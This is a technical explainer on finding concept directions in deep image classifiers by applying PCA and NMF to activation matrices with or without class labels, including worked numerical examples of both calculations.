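# Finding Concepts in Deep Image Classifiers with PCA and NMF, Without Class Information

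## Concept directions in image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Its developers choose the classes and supply labelled training pictures, but training determines what the many layers between picture and score compute. The numbers these layers produce, called activations, have no obvious meaning to a person. Concept discovery is the search for structure in the activations that corresponds to things people can name, such as sky, fur or a wheel.

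Principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are standard statistical methods for finding concept directions. Each approximates a large table of numbers with a small set of recurring patterns. When the table contains a classifier's activations, these patterns are directions, and some of them match visual properties that people can name. The best-known studies ran the methods on pictures of one class at a time, but neither method requires this. Activations from pictures of every class can go into the same table, which allows the search to run without using class labels.

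### From picture to class score

The classifiers discussed here are convolutional networks, which keep the layout of the picture as they process it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the shapes of the intermediate results in ResNet-50, a widely used network of fifty layers. The input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Later grids have 28 × 28 positions with 256 values each, then 14 × 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 × 7 with 2,048. Each of these later grids is called a feature map. The 2,048 values at each position in the last one belong to separate channels, and each channel is the output of one learned filter.

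*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the vector of channel values at a single position a patch embedding, because it relates to a patch of the input image. In the 7 × 7 map, each position corresponds to a cell of 32 × 32 pixels, although pixels well outside the cell also affect the values. Because the network applies the same filters everywhere, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) treats the vectors from all positions as the same type of description, each with its own field of view. They can therefore go into one table, the activation matrix A, with one patch embedding per row and one channel per column. For a thousand images, the last feature map of ResNet-50 gives 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Most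 recent convolutional networks set negative activations to zero, an operation called ReLU, so A usually has no negative entries.

In ResNet-50 and many other networks only two operations lie between the last feature map and the class scores. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over all positions, which leaves one vector for the whole image. A linear layer then multiplies this vector by a vector of weights for each class and adds a constant. Let xₚ be the patch embedding at position p, P the number of positions, g the weight vector of a class and b its constant. The score S of that class is

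S = g · (1/P) Σₚ xₚ + b = (1/P) Σₚ (g · xₚ) + b

In the right-hand form, the score is an average of contributions, one from each patch. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this identity, with sums in place of averages and without the constant, to map the regions that support a class. They trained their version of the GoogLeNet network with only image-level labels. Bounding boxes derived from its maps had a top-5 error of 43 per cent on the ImageNet validation set, compared with about 51 per cent for a gradient-based method on GoogLeNet. The patch embeddings of a late layer thus retain a good deal of information about which objects are where, even though the training labels did not include locations.

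The identity also implies that adding δ times a vector v to every patch embedding changes a class's score by δ(g · v) in any image, so g · v measures the direction's effect on that class. This doesn't hold at earlier layers, because nonlinear operations still follow and the same step has different effects in different images. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last feature map because they have to average over many images at earlier layers.

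### The linear representation hypothesis

Each patch embedding is a point in a space with one axis per channel. These axes are the layer's natural basis. The simplest hypothesis is that each concept has its own axis, so that one channel responds to wheels and another to grass. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) object that a layer has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network probably needs. They tested the hypothesis mainly on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with annotations for 1,197 concepts. For each concept, they compared the best single channel with a learned weighted combination of channels.

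On held-out images, the combinations did better on average, both at outlining a concept and at deciding whether an image contained it. For some colours the gain was up to fourfold. In the last convolutional layer, outlining worked best with about 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi fitted every combination using concept annotations, so their result shows that useful combinations exist, but not that a search without annotations would find them.

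A weighted combination of channels is a direction in activation space, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues and separates two readings. The strong reading is that every feature a network uses has a linear direction. There are counterexamples, mostly from language models, some of which arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak reading, that some features have linear directions, is much safer, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute. They want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. This is sound advice for concept discovery, since a wheel direction in one layer of one network is no evidence for a fur direction in another.

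Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers that researchers fit to a layer's activations without changing the network. If a probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the channels is enough to predict the property. Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the ImageNet classes along the depth of ResNet-50. The probes' error fell at nearly every step, from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last feature map. Training directly optimizes linear separability of the classes only at the last layer, so the improvement before it is a by-product.

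Those probes predict classes such as "zebra" rather than concepts such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes the standard procedure for finding a concept's direction. An analyst gathers photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, fits a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the direction for stripes. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) reports a broader test on ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet pictures in which people marked how each object varies, for instance in size or position. Linear decoders on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 and of a vision transformer predicted most of these factors significantly better than chance. Decoders for "darker" and "brighter" could also succeed on raw pixels or on an untrained network, in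 which case their success would not be evidence of anything the network learned.

The same paper offers a theoretical reason for the pattern. It assumes that a vector of hidden factors generates each image, that different vectors always give different images, and that the vectors of each class cluster around a centre on a sphere, following a bell-shaped distribution called the von Mises–Fisher. Under these assumptions, a network that reaches the global minimum of the usual classification loss recovers the hidden factors up to a linear map. In simulations with five factors, recovery was almost perfect, with an R² of 99.8 per cent, but R² fell to 82.1 per cent with twenty factors and to 65.5 per cent with five factors and very tight clusters. Real photographs may not meet the assumptions. Even if they do, a linear map can mix and skew the axes, so a further step is needed to find the factors,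 which may lie along directions that match no channel and are not perpendicular to one another.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes at least three meanings of "linear": a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept, the concept has a direction, and the vectors of simple concepts add up to the vector of their combination. Probes establish separability, which does not guarantee a consistent direction. PCA and NMF rely on additivity. The paper also treats it as unsettled whether linear structure carries over between visually unrelated kinds of image. This is a concern for class-agnostic work, because one "wheel" component for all images makes sense only if the wheels of lorries and bicycles share a direction.

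A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) makes this point and treats intervention, changing the activations and observing the output, as the stronger test. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation and using it. A probe may fail only because the analyst tested for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, in which probes for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. A search without labels at least does not require the analyst to guess the right definition in advance.

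### The common form A ≈ UV

If concept vectors do add up, a patch that shows a boat against the sky has an embedding close to some amount of a sky vector plus some amount of a boat vector. For all patches at once, this is the statement

A ≈ UV

V has k rows, and each row is a component, that is, one direction in activation space. U has one row per patch and k columns, and its entries are the coefficients: the amount of each component that goes into rebuilding each patch embedding. The number k is the rank, and the analyst chooses it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for extracting concepts without concept labels all fit this form. Each looks for the U and V that minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UV, and the methods differ in the constraints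 they add:

- K-means gives each patch a coefficient of one for a single component and zero for the rest, so that a cluster centre stands in for the embedding.
- PCA requires the components to have unit length and to be perpendicular to one another.
- NMF allows no negative numbers in U or V.
- A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients from A with a neural network and lets only a limited number of them differ from zero for each patch.

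Without a constraint, infinitely many sets of components reconstruct the activations equally well. For any invertible k × k matrix M, UV equals (UM)(M⁻¹V), so the components in M⁻¹V can replace those in V without changing the reconstruction. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) calls this problem non-identifiability. It notes that sparse autoencoders have this problem in practice, since small changes in the settings or the starting point can produce very different components with similar reconstruction error. Each of the four constraints narrows the choice, but none is defined in terms of concepts, so a component may not match anything nameable even when reconstruction error is low.

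### Concept labels, class labels and no labels

Discussions of "unsupervised" concept discovery often fail to distinguish concept labels, which indicate that an image or region contains a concept such as stripes, from class labels, which indicate that the image is of a class such as zebra. A method may use either, both or neither.

The surveys do not consistently distinguish methods that need no concept labels from methods that need no class labels. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) uses "supervised" only for methods that start from predefined concepts, for example from labelled examples, so a method that depends on class labels can still count as unsupervised. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes networks that learn concepts from task labels alone as "completely unsupervised" in the space of concepts, but in the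 same sentence counts the task labels as weak supervision. Zhang and colleagues write that ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments, learns from images of the target classes "without any labels", although someone has to know the images' classes to select them.

PCA and NMF take only an activation matrix and a rank as input, so they need neither concept labels nor class labels. Class labels can affect the result only through the choice of images, as they did in the best-known studies. ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, and CRAFT, a method from Fel's group, both factorise activations from the images of one class at a time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate factorisation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of the 200 classes in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs.

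Even when the search for concept directions uses no labels, the classifier was trained on class labels, which shaped the activations being factorised. The resulting components also have no names. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) suggests that a person could name a direction by looking at the patches with the largest projections onto it, and it assigns concept labels to the directions when it evaluates them. These labels are added after the directions are found, so they do not influence the search.

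### Components and binary detectors

PCA and NMF give each image patch a graded score for each component. One patch may score high and its neighbour low, and neither method sets the score at which a patch counts as "sky". Zhang and colleagues see graded scores as an advantage over clustering, in which a patch either belongs to a concept or does not, because they preserve more of the information the classifier needs for its predictions.

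A binary concept detector consists of a direction w and a threshold t, and it detects the concept in a patch with embedding x whenever w · x exceeds t. For training, Doumanoglou and colleagues use the smooth version y = σ(w · x − t), where the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. They learn the directions and thresholds together, without concept labels, by looking for boundaries that sort the patches into groups so that each patch belongs to only a few. They reason that a small region of an image usually shows only a few of the many possible concepts.

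Squared reconstruction error is summed over all patches, so a component that accounts for large activations in many of them lowers the error more than one for a small, rare object, even a distinctive one. A detector doesn't have to reconstruct the patches, so it can pick out a compact group of them. But a set of yes-or-no outputs alone cannot reconstruct an embedding, so one cannot simply pass the result back to the classifier to check whether its prediction changes.

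The two kinds of direction are also used differently: components are added together to build an embedding, while a detector's direction is multiplied with an embedding to read it. Doumanoglou and colleagues call the direction along which the network writes a concept its encoding direction, and the direction that reads the concept its decoding direction. These can differ. Suppose a two-channel embedding is α(1, 0) + β(1, 1), where α is the amount of the concept and β is unrelated variation. The encoding direction is (1, 0), but the inner product of the embedding with (1, 0) is α + β, which includes the unrelated variation. The inner product with (1, −1) is α, so (1, −1) is the decoding direction. PCA cannot represent this difference because its components are perpendicular unit vectors, so the coefficient of each component is the inner product of the mean-subtracted embedding with that same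 component. NMF components need not be perpendicular, and when they are not, the coefficient of one depends on the others.

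## Choosing the images: one class or the whole dataset

A class-conditioned analysis factorises a separate activation matrix for each class of interest, using only images of that class. A class-agnostic analysis factorises one matrix built from images of all kinds. Not all published methods fit exactly into one of these categories. They also differ in what each row of the matrix describes, and some reintroduce classes after the factorisation.

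### How earlier methods built the matrix

For ICE, Zhang and colleagues flatten the last feature maps of one class's training images into an activation matrix, with one row for each position in each image, and factorise it at ranks from 5 to 50. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the matrix for ResNet-50 has roughly 64,000 rows. For a new image, they keep the components fixed and solve only for the coefficients. To show what a component responds to, they average its coefficients over each image, pick the images with the highest averages and highlight the positions where the rescaled coefficient exceeds 0.5.

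They use one class because most patch embeddings then describe some part of the same kind of object, such as the eye, mouth or ear of a dog. The directions that recur most often should then correspond to those parts. However, the analysis has to be repeated for each class, and their evaluation on ImageNet and CUB, which also included PCA and clustering, took around 1,000 hours of computing.

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also work on one class at a time, but they select images by the model's prediction, regardless of the label. A photograph of an astronaut that the network classifies as a shovel goes in the shovel set. They argue that using only correctly classified images would hide the model's biases and failures. They then cut random crops from the images, resize each crop to the network's input size, and average the resulting activations over all positions. Each row of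 their matrix therefore describes a crop rather than a single position in a feature map.

The paper uses crops to avoid problems with two earlier methods, ACE and ICE. ACE fills the area around an image segment with a baseline value, which can introduce artefacts, whereas many networks already see crops during training. According to the paper, ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so any such split would have to come from the image border or from the surroundings that each patch embedding takes in.

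CRAFT also has a recursive step. When a component is hard to interpret, Fel and colleagues take the 10 per cent of crops with the highest coefficients for it, compute their activations at an earlier layer and run NMF again. They reason that a classifier has to bring the images of a class together by its final layer, and that distinct concepts can merge on the way. On this view, a class is a group of images that forms at the output, so factorising its activations one layer back is already a recursive step. CRAFT can start from any set of images that someone wants to explain, not only a class, and the paper mentions the whole dataset as one possibility.

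Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, start with the whole dataset. They kept one in ten of the ImageNet training images, across all 1,000 classes, and averaged each image's activations over all positions in a late layer of Inception-v3. This gave them a matrix with one vector per image. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation that also underlies PCA, to this matrix. SVD returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the data they account for.

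Graziani and colleagues use classes only in the next step, where they rank the directions for each class. They multiply the activations of each image by the gradient of the class's output, project the product onto every direction and average over the images of the class. They then subtract the corresponding average for all other images and divide the difference by the standard deviation among those other images. The highest-scoring directions become the candidate concepts of the class.

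Some candidate directions respond to unrelated things. The one for "police van" responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to the chests of dogs. To split such a direction, Graziani and colleagues take the images with the highest coefficients, use hierarchical clustering to decide how many groups they form, and refine the groups with k-means. They discard very small groups, such as those with fewer than five images, and use the mean activation of each remaining group as a new direction. Splitting the police-van direction gave one direction for the police logo and another for dog fur, but the new directions are no longer perpendicular.

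The oldest of these methods does not use the classifier's outputs. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stack the patch embeddings of a set of images in the same layout that ICE later used, apply NMF, and reshape each column of coefficients into heat maps, one per image. They tested this on five sets of 5 to 41 photographs, each set taken on a single occasion. In pictures of a gymnast, NMF with one component highlighted most of her body. With two components it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it separated her arms from her legs, and with four it also picked out the beam. The method also decomposed pictures of pyramids and of the Taj Mahal, although neither is an ImageNet class.

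People had nevertheless sorted the images by subject beforehand. In their larger tests on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Collins and colleagues used one set per class, with 69 to 2,008 images each. The components could still capture something other than the class. When motorbike images were split into four components, one picked out the people, who appear in 60 per cent of those images. But the best number of components on the small sets was between 3 and 5, so these results give little evidence of how NMF behaves with hundreds of components and a mixed collection.

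Class information can also influence the factorisation without changing which images are used. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) trains a linear classifier to separate class A from class B and computes its score z for every patch embedding. It sets embeddings with negative scores to zero, multiplies the others by z, and then runs NMF with six components, so the factorisation concentrates on what distinguishes A from B. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) uses class labels to help choose the rank. It tries ranks from 6 to 16 and, for each component, computes the fraction of its top 10 per cent of patches that comes from its dominant class. A high average fraction raises a rank's score, and uneven coverage of the classes lowers it. The patches appear to come from several classes, but the score favours components specific to one class over those shared by many, such as sky.

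### Building a class-agnostic matrix

A class-agnostic analysis needs a layer, a broad set of images and a way to keep the matrix small enough to handle.

The last feature map is the usual choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier layers respond more to edges and textures than to whole concepts. Collins and colleagues compared layers of VGG-19 by how well each component overlapped its best-matching labelled part. They found clear differences between blocks of layers, but no steady progression within a block. The merging of concepts that CRAFT is designed to undo may be a bigger problem when the matrix includes all classes. If the last layer has already grouped images by class, some components may represent whole classes rather than parts or materials. In ResNet-50, the obvious alternative is the map with 14 × 14 positions and 1,024 channels, which takes twice as much memory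 per image as the last map.

A factorisation can only find concepts that appear in the images. The classifier's training images are a natural source, and the analyst can ignore their labels. A different collection also works. For networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden, the annotated collection that Fong and Vedaldi used in their tests. They used Broden's annotations only for scoring.

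Memory is the main practical obstacle. At four bytes per number, one image takes 49 × 2,048 × 4 bytes in the last feature map of ResNet-50, or about 0.4 MB. For the ImageNet training set, with 1.28 million images, the size of the matrix depends on how the analyst samples it:

| Images | Rows per image | Total rows | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, about 1,300 images | 49 (every position) | 64,000 | 0.5 GB |
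| All images | 49 (every position) | 62.8 million | 514 GB |
| All images | 1 (average) | 1.28 million | 10.5 GB |
| One image in ten | 4 (random positions) | 512,000 | 4.2 GB |
| One image in ten | 1 (average) | 128,000 | 1.0 GB |

Collins and colleagues could factorise more than 6,000 images at once with five components on a single Titan X graphics card. ImageNet has more than 200 times as many images. PCA needs less memory than NMF because it uses only the covariances between channels. A program can add these up batch by batch in a 2,048 × 2,048 table, without holding the full matrix.

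The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer images. *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, presented an earlier version of the SVD method that used only one training image in a hundred, about 13 per class. It still found recognisable directions for zebra coats, lionfish fins and the glossy reflections of bubbles. But these are prominent features of their classes, so the result doesn't show that such a small sample would reveal a rare or inconspicuous concept.

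Averaging over positions saves memory too, but it blends concepts that were separate in the feature map. Doumanoglou and colleagues reduced each feature map to 2 × 2 positions before running NMF. For a 7 × 7 map, the standard procedure averages 16 positions into each of the four vectors, so an object that occupies one position contributes a sixteenth of the result. Averaging over the whole image reduces the contribution to 1/49. Drawing a few random positions from each image leaves each sampled patch embedding intact and loses relatively little variety, because neighbouring embeddings describe overlapping parts of the picture. Sampling is better for small objects if there are enough images for some of the sampled positions to land on them.

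### What a shared set of components offers

Factorising each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately with 25 components gives 25,000 components in a space of 2,048 dimensions. In their comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues observe that the components of all classes together typically outnumber the channels. Many of the 25,000 are probably near-duplicates, such as a grass component for each grazing animal, but the separate factorisations don't link them. Someone would have to match the duplicates afterwards and name each component.

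A class-agnostic factorisation gives one set of components for all images. If a patch of a lorry has a coefficient of 2 for the wheel component and a patch of a bicycle has a coefficient of 1, the two numbers are comparable because they refer to the same vector. The components also apply to images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and they can reveal properties that unrelated classes have in common. For example, the direction that Graziani and colleagues found for zebras also responded to the text of a restaurant menu, which forms black and white stripes. A matrix of zebra images alone would not have revealed this because it would have contained no menus.

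The police-van direction shows a risk of the same arrangement, which is that vans and dogs can end up on one component for no apparent reason. Such mixing was the exception in Graziani and colleagues' data. When they clustered the images that most strongly activated each singular vector, the images formed a single group for most vectors, whereas they formed two or more for many individual channels. The number of groups depends on a distance threshold that the analyst sets, so the comparison with channels is more informative than the count.

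Analyzing the whole dataset is also a weak way to find distinctions between similar classes. Graziani and colleagues also ran their method on small subsets of ImageNet, including ten dog breeds. The directions they found for the dogs mostly concerned the shape of the head, such as the straight ears of the dingo and the long, bent ears of the beagle. For rugby and soccer balls, the leading directions were the shape of the rugby ball and the surface pattern of the soccer ball. Such details account for much of the variation among ten breeds or two kinds of ball, but very little of the variation among a thousand classes.

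### Dilution

A simple calculation shows how quickly a class-specific concept can fade. Suppose the concept is either on or off: along its direction, a patch embedding has the value s in a share p of the patches and 0 in the rest. The mean value is ps and the mean square is ps², so the variance is

ps² − (ps)² = p(1 − p)s²

Suppose the concept occurs in only one of 1,000 equally large classes and fills 10 per cent of the patches there. Within that class, p is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09s². In the matrix of all classes, p is 0.0001 and the variance is about 0.0001s². This is about 900 times smaller, so the concept would have to be 30 times as strong to have the same variance. Because PCA orders its components by variance, a direction that would rank early when PCA uses only that class may come after hundreds of others, or blend with them, when it uses all classes.

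NMF does not subtract the mean, so the concept's mean square matters instead of its variance. If no other component covers any part of the concept, leaving it out adds ps² to the average squared error per patch. This added error is 0.1s² within the class and 0.0001s² across the whole dataset, which is 1,000 times smaller.

The full matrix still contains every patch that shows the concept, but the same k components must now also represent patterns from 999 other classes. Sampling removes some of the patches that show the concept. Taking four positions from one image in ten gives 512,000 rows, of which only about 51 would show it.

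Concepts that many classes share lose much less variance. If such a concept fills 10 per cent of the patches in half of the classes and is absent from the rest, p is 0.05 in the full matrix and the variance is 0.0475s², a little over half of its value within a single class that contains the concept. A class-agnostic factorisation therefore favours sky, grass and fur over the markings of a particular bird.

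At the other extreme, a concept can be too common within its class. When p is 1, the variance is zero and PCA cannot find the concept. Fel and colleagues give the example of dog heads. If every image in the dog class contains one, PCA may treat the head as unimportant to that class. They add that this limitation may be of interest when studying all classes at once, perhaps because most images across all classes have no dog head, so p falls below 1 and the variance is no longer zero. This applies mainly when each row averages over a whole image. With one row per patch, the head's presence varies even within the dog class, because it fills only part of each image. In the example with 1,000 classes, adding the other classes raises the variance only if the concept fills more than about 99.9 per cent of the rows in its own class.

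CRAFT's recursion could recover some diluted concepts without class labels, because it selects crops by their coefficients. An analyst could take the tenth of all patches with the highest coefficients for a broad component, such as fur, and factorise only those. If they include every patch with the rare concept, the concept's share rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent and its variance increases about tenfold. Three such rounds would restore the 10 per cent share it had within its class. This assumes that each round keeps all the patches with the concept, which is plausible for a kind of fur but less so for an object that appears in varied surroundings.

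### An untested comparison

Doumanoglou and colleagues warn in an appendix that PCA and NMF "could be less effective" in the class-agnostic setting than the class-conditioned methods built on them. Their concern is the number of components, not dilution. They request 75% to 100% as many components as there are channels, and as the two numbers get closer, NMF can return the channels themselves. The ranking step of Graziani and colleagues also needs a class, because it uses the gradients of a particular output. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore left out that step, along with CRAFT's recursion, and ran plain PCA and NMF on activations from all images.

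The warning is reasonable, but they did not test it, and it helps the case for the new method they propose in the same paper. They also describe all the earlier work as class-conditioned, which is too broad. That description fits ICE and the examples in CRAFT, but Graziani and colleagues computed their main SVD on images of all classes and used class information only to rank the results.

No published study appears to have compared the two protocols directly. Studies that compare factorisation methods generally use only one protocol. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), for example, compares PCA, NMF and k-means on three networks, extracting concepts separately for each of ten ImageNet classes and averaging the results. Doumanoglou and colleagues call a direct comparison with the earlier implementations "unfair or infeasible".

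Comparing the two choices seems feasible, at least for the core methods. One could use the same network, layer and images, fit one factorisation to all the images and a separate one to each class, and check how well each approach recovers the same list of labelled concepts. Making the comparison fair is harder. Factorising 1,000 classes separately with 25 components each gives 25,000 chances to match a label, while PCA on the full matrix gives at most 2,048. The comparison would have to limit both approaches to the same total number of components, which would require choosing which of the 25,000 to keep.

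## Computing the components with PCA and NMF

Let the activation matrix A have N rows and C columns. PCA and NMF both look for the coefficients U and the k components V that minimise ‖A − UV‖², the sum of the squared differences between A and its reconstruction. According to Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, this measure is popular because it suits data with Gaussian noise and because, without constraints on U and V, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best approximation efficiently. PCA can therefore be computed with SVD, but NMF does not allow negative numbers in U or V, which makes the best approximation hard to find.

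### The PCA calculation

PCA begins by centring the data. Let μ be the mean of all patch embeddings, and let Ā be the matrix that remains after subtracting μ from every row of A. PCA then solves

minimise ‖Ā − UV‖² subject to VVᵀ = I

Here I is the identity matrix, so the constraint makes the components perpendicular unit vectors. SVD factors Ā into the product LDR. The columns of L and the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ …, called singular values. The first k rows of R are the components, and the first k columns of LD are the coefficients. Component i accounts for dᵢ² / (d₁² + d₂² + …) of the variance. No matrix of rank k is closer to Ā than the product of these coefficients and components, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which Fel and colleagues cite in their comparison of methods.

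The same components can be computed from just the covariances between channels. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) uses PCA and NMF to study how deliberately manipulated images change the concepts in a classifier. Its PCA components are the k eigenvectors of the C × C covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a covariance matrix, this factor equals the variance of the data along the eigenvector. The coefficients of a new patch embedding are its inner products with the components after subtracting μ.

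### The NMF calculation

NMF leaves the mean in place, since subtracting it would create negative entries, and solves

minimise ‖A − UV‖² subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

where the inequalities apply to every entry. This problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. It becomes much easier when one of the two matrices stays fixed. For a fixed V, finding the best U is a convex problem called non-negative least squares, and it splits into a separate small problem for each patch. For a fixed U, finding V splits in the same way by channel. Almost all the algorithms that Gillis reviews therefore alternate between the two matrices. They can stop at a solution that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists elsewhere.

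The best-known version uses multiplicative updates:

U ← U ∘ (AVᵀ) / (UVVᵀ)

V ← V ∘ (UᵀA) / (UᵀUV)

The symbol ∘ and the division both work entry by entry. An entry grows if a slight increase would reduce the error, and shrinks if a slight increase would raise it. Because every factor is non-negative, no entry can change sign. The updates take two lines of code and never increase the error, but they converge slowly. An entry that reaches zero also stays there, even when raising it would reduce the error. One remedy is to keep all entries above a tiny positive number.

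Hierarchical alternating least squares costs about the same per round and usually converges much faster. It updates the coefficients of one component at a time. If uⱼ is the column of coefficients for component vⱼ, the update is

uⱼ ← max(0, (Avⱼᵀ − Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ(vᵢvⱼᵀ)) / ‖vⱼ‖²)

The algorithm subtracts what the other components already account for, fits vⱼ to the remainder and replaces negative results with zero. It then updates the components in the same way. Gillis compared four algorithms on 2,429 small photographs of faces and on a collection of documents, running each algorithm from the same ten random starting points. Hierarchical alternating least squares reached the lowest error on both datasets in the time allowed.

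The simplest way to start is to fill U and V with random numbers between 0 and 1. Components must not start out identical with identical coefficients, because multiplicative updates would keep them identical. Other options are to start from the cluster centres of k-means, from actual rows of A, or from the SVD, keeping only the positive or only the negative part of each direction. Most of these strategies don't guarantee a good result, so Gillis mentions running the algorithm from several starts and keeping the solution with the smallest error. It then makes sense to rescale each component to unit length. Doubling a component and halving its coefficients leaves UV unchanged, so the coefficients of different components can't be compared unless the components share a common scale.

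### An example with eyes and wheels

Suppose a layer has three channels and represents "eye" along the direction (3, 1, 0) and "wheel" along (0, 1, 3). The data consist of four patches: a weak eye (3, 1, 0), a strong eye (6, 2, 0), a weak wheel (0, 1, 3) and a strong wheel (0, 2, 6).

For PCA, the mean is μ = (2.25, 1.5, 2.25). After subtracting it, the patches become (0.75, −0.5, −2.25), (3.75, 0.5, −2.25), (−2.25, −0.5, 0.75) and (−2.25, 0.5, 3.75). Averaging the products of each pair of channels over the four patches gives the covariance matrix, whose rows are

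(6.1875, 0.375, −5.0625)

(0.375, 0.25, 0.375)

(−5.0625, 0.375, 6.1875)

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1) gives (11.25, 0, −11.25), so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector with a variance of 11.25. Likewise, (3, 2, 3) is an eigenvector with a variance of 1.375. The remaining perpendicular direction, (1, −3, 1), has a variance of zero. The first component therefore accounts for 11.25 / 12.625, or 89 per cent, of the variance, and the second for 11 per cent.

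Each component mixes eye and wheel, so neither is a concept. The vector (3, 2, 3) is the sum of eye and wheel, and it measures the overall strength of a patch, whatever the patch shows. The vector (1, 0, −1) is a third of their difference, and it contrasts eyes with wheels.

NMF at rank 2 returns the concepts themselves. As an example of how an algorithm finds them, the multiplicative update can start with the components (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) and every coefficient set to 1. These values reconstruct the weak eye as (3, 2, 3). The update changes its coefficients to 7/11 and 4/11, giving the first component more weight than the second. Updating V then turns (2, 1, 1) into (2.48, 1.00, 0.75). A second round gives (3.05, 0.99, 0.34), and further rounds move it towards (3, 1, 0). By symmetry, the other component moves towards (0, 1, 3).

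The table shows the coefficients of both methods. For readability, the components keep the whole-number lengths above instead of unit length.

| Patch | PCA: (1, 0, −1) | PCA: (3, 2, 3) | NMF: (3, 1, 0) | NMF: (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak eye | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong eye | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak wheel | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong wheel | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

Both methods reconstruct all four patches exactly, though PCA does so only after the mean is added back, so a perfect reconstruction does not show that a method has found the concepts.

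The zeros in the NMF columns are typical. At any solution to which the algorithm can converge, each entry of U and V is either zero or at a value where small changes don't affect the error. Gillis uses this condition to explain why NMF produces many exact zeros even though no term in the objective favors them.

For a new image, the components stay fixed and only the coefficients are unknown. Solving the non-negative least squares problem gives the coefficients that NMF would have assigned. *Sparks of Explainability* points out that these depend non-linearly on the activations, whereas those of PCA depend linearly. The non-linearity comes from the constraint, because a coefficient that the best fit would make negative becomes zero and the others have to adjust. For their heat maps, Mikriukov and colleagues use the inner product of the new embedding with each component as a shortcut. For the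 weak eye, this gives 10 for the eye component and 1 for the wheel component. The wheel value is above zero even though there is no wheel, because both components use the second channel.

### Signs, cancellation and right angles in PCA

The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary. If (1, 0, −1) is a solution, so is (−1, 0, 1) with all its coefficients negated, and different programs may return different signs. In the example, the patches with the highest coefficients show eyes under one sign and wheels under the other. An analyst who looks only at the highest coefficients will therefore miss half of what the component responds to.

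Because its coefficients and components can both be negative, PCA can also add activity to a patch and then subtract it. The weak eye has no activity in the third channel. PCA reconstructs this zero by starting with 2.25 from the mean, subtracting 1.5 through the contrast component and subtracting 0.75 through the strength component. If the analyst keeps only the contrast component, PCA subtracts too little or too much. It then reconstructs the strong eye as (5.25, 1.5, −0.75), although a ReLU layer cannot produce a negative activation. Fel and colleagues consider this a problem because the classifier's later layers would receive an input unlike any they received in training.

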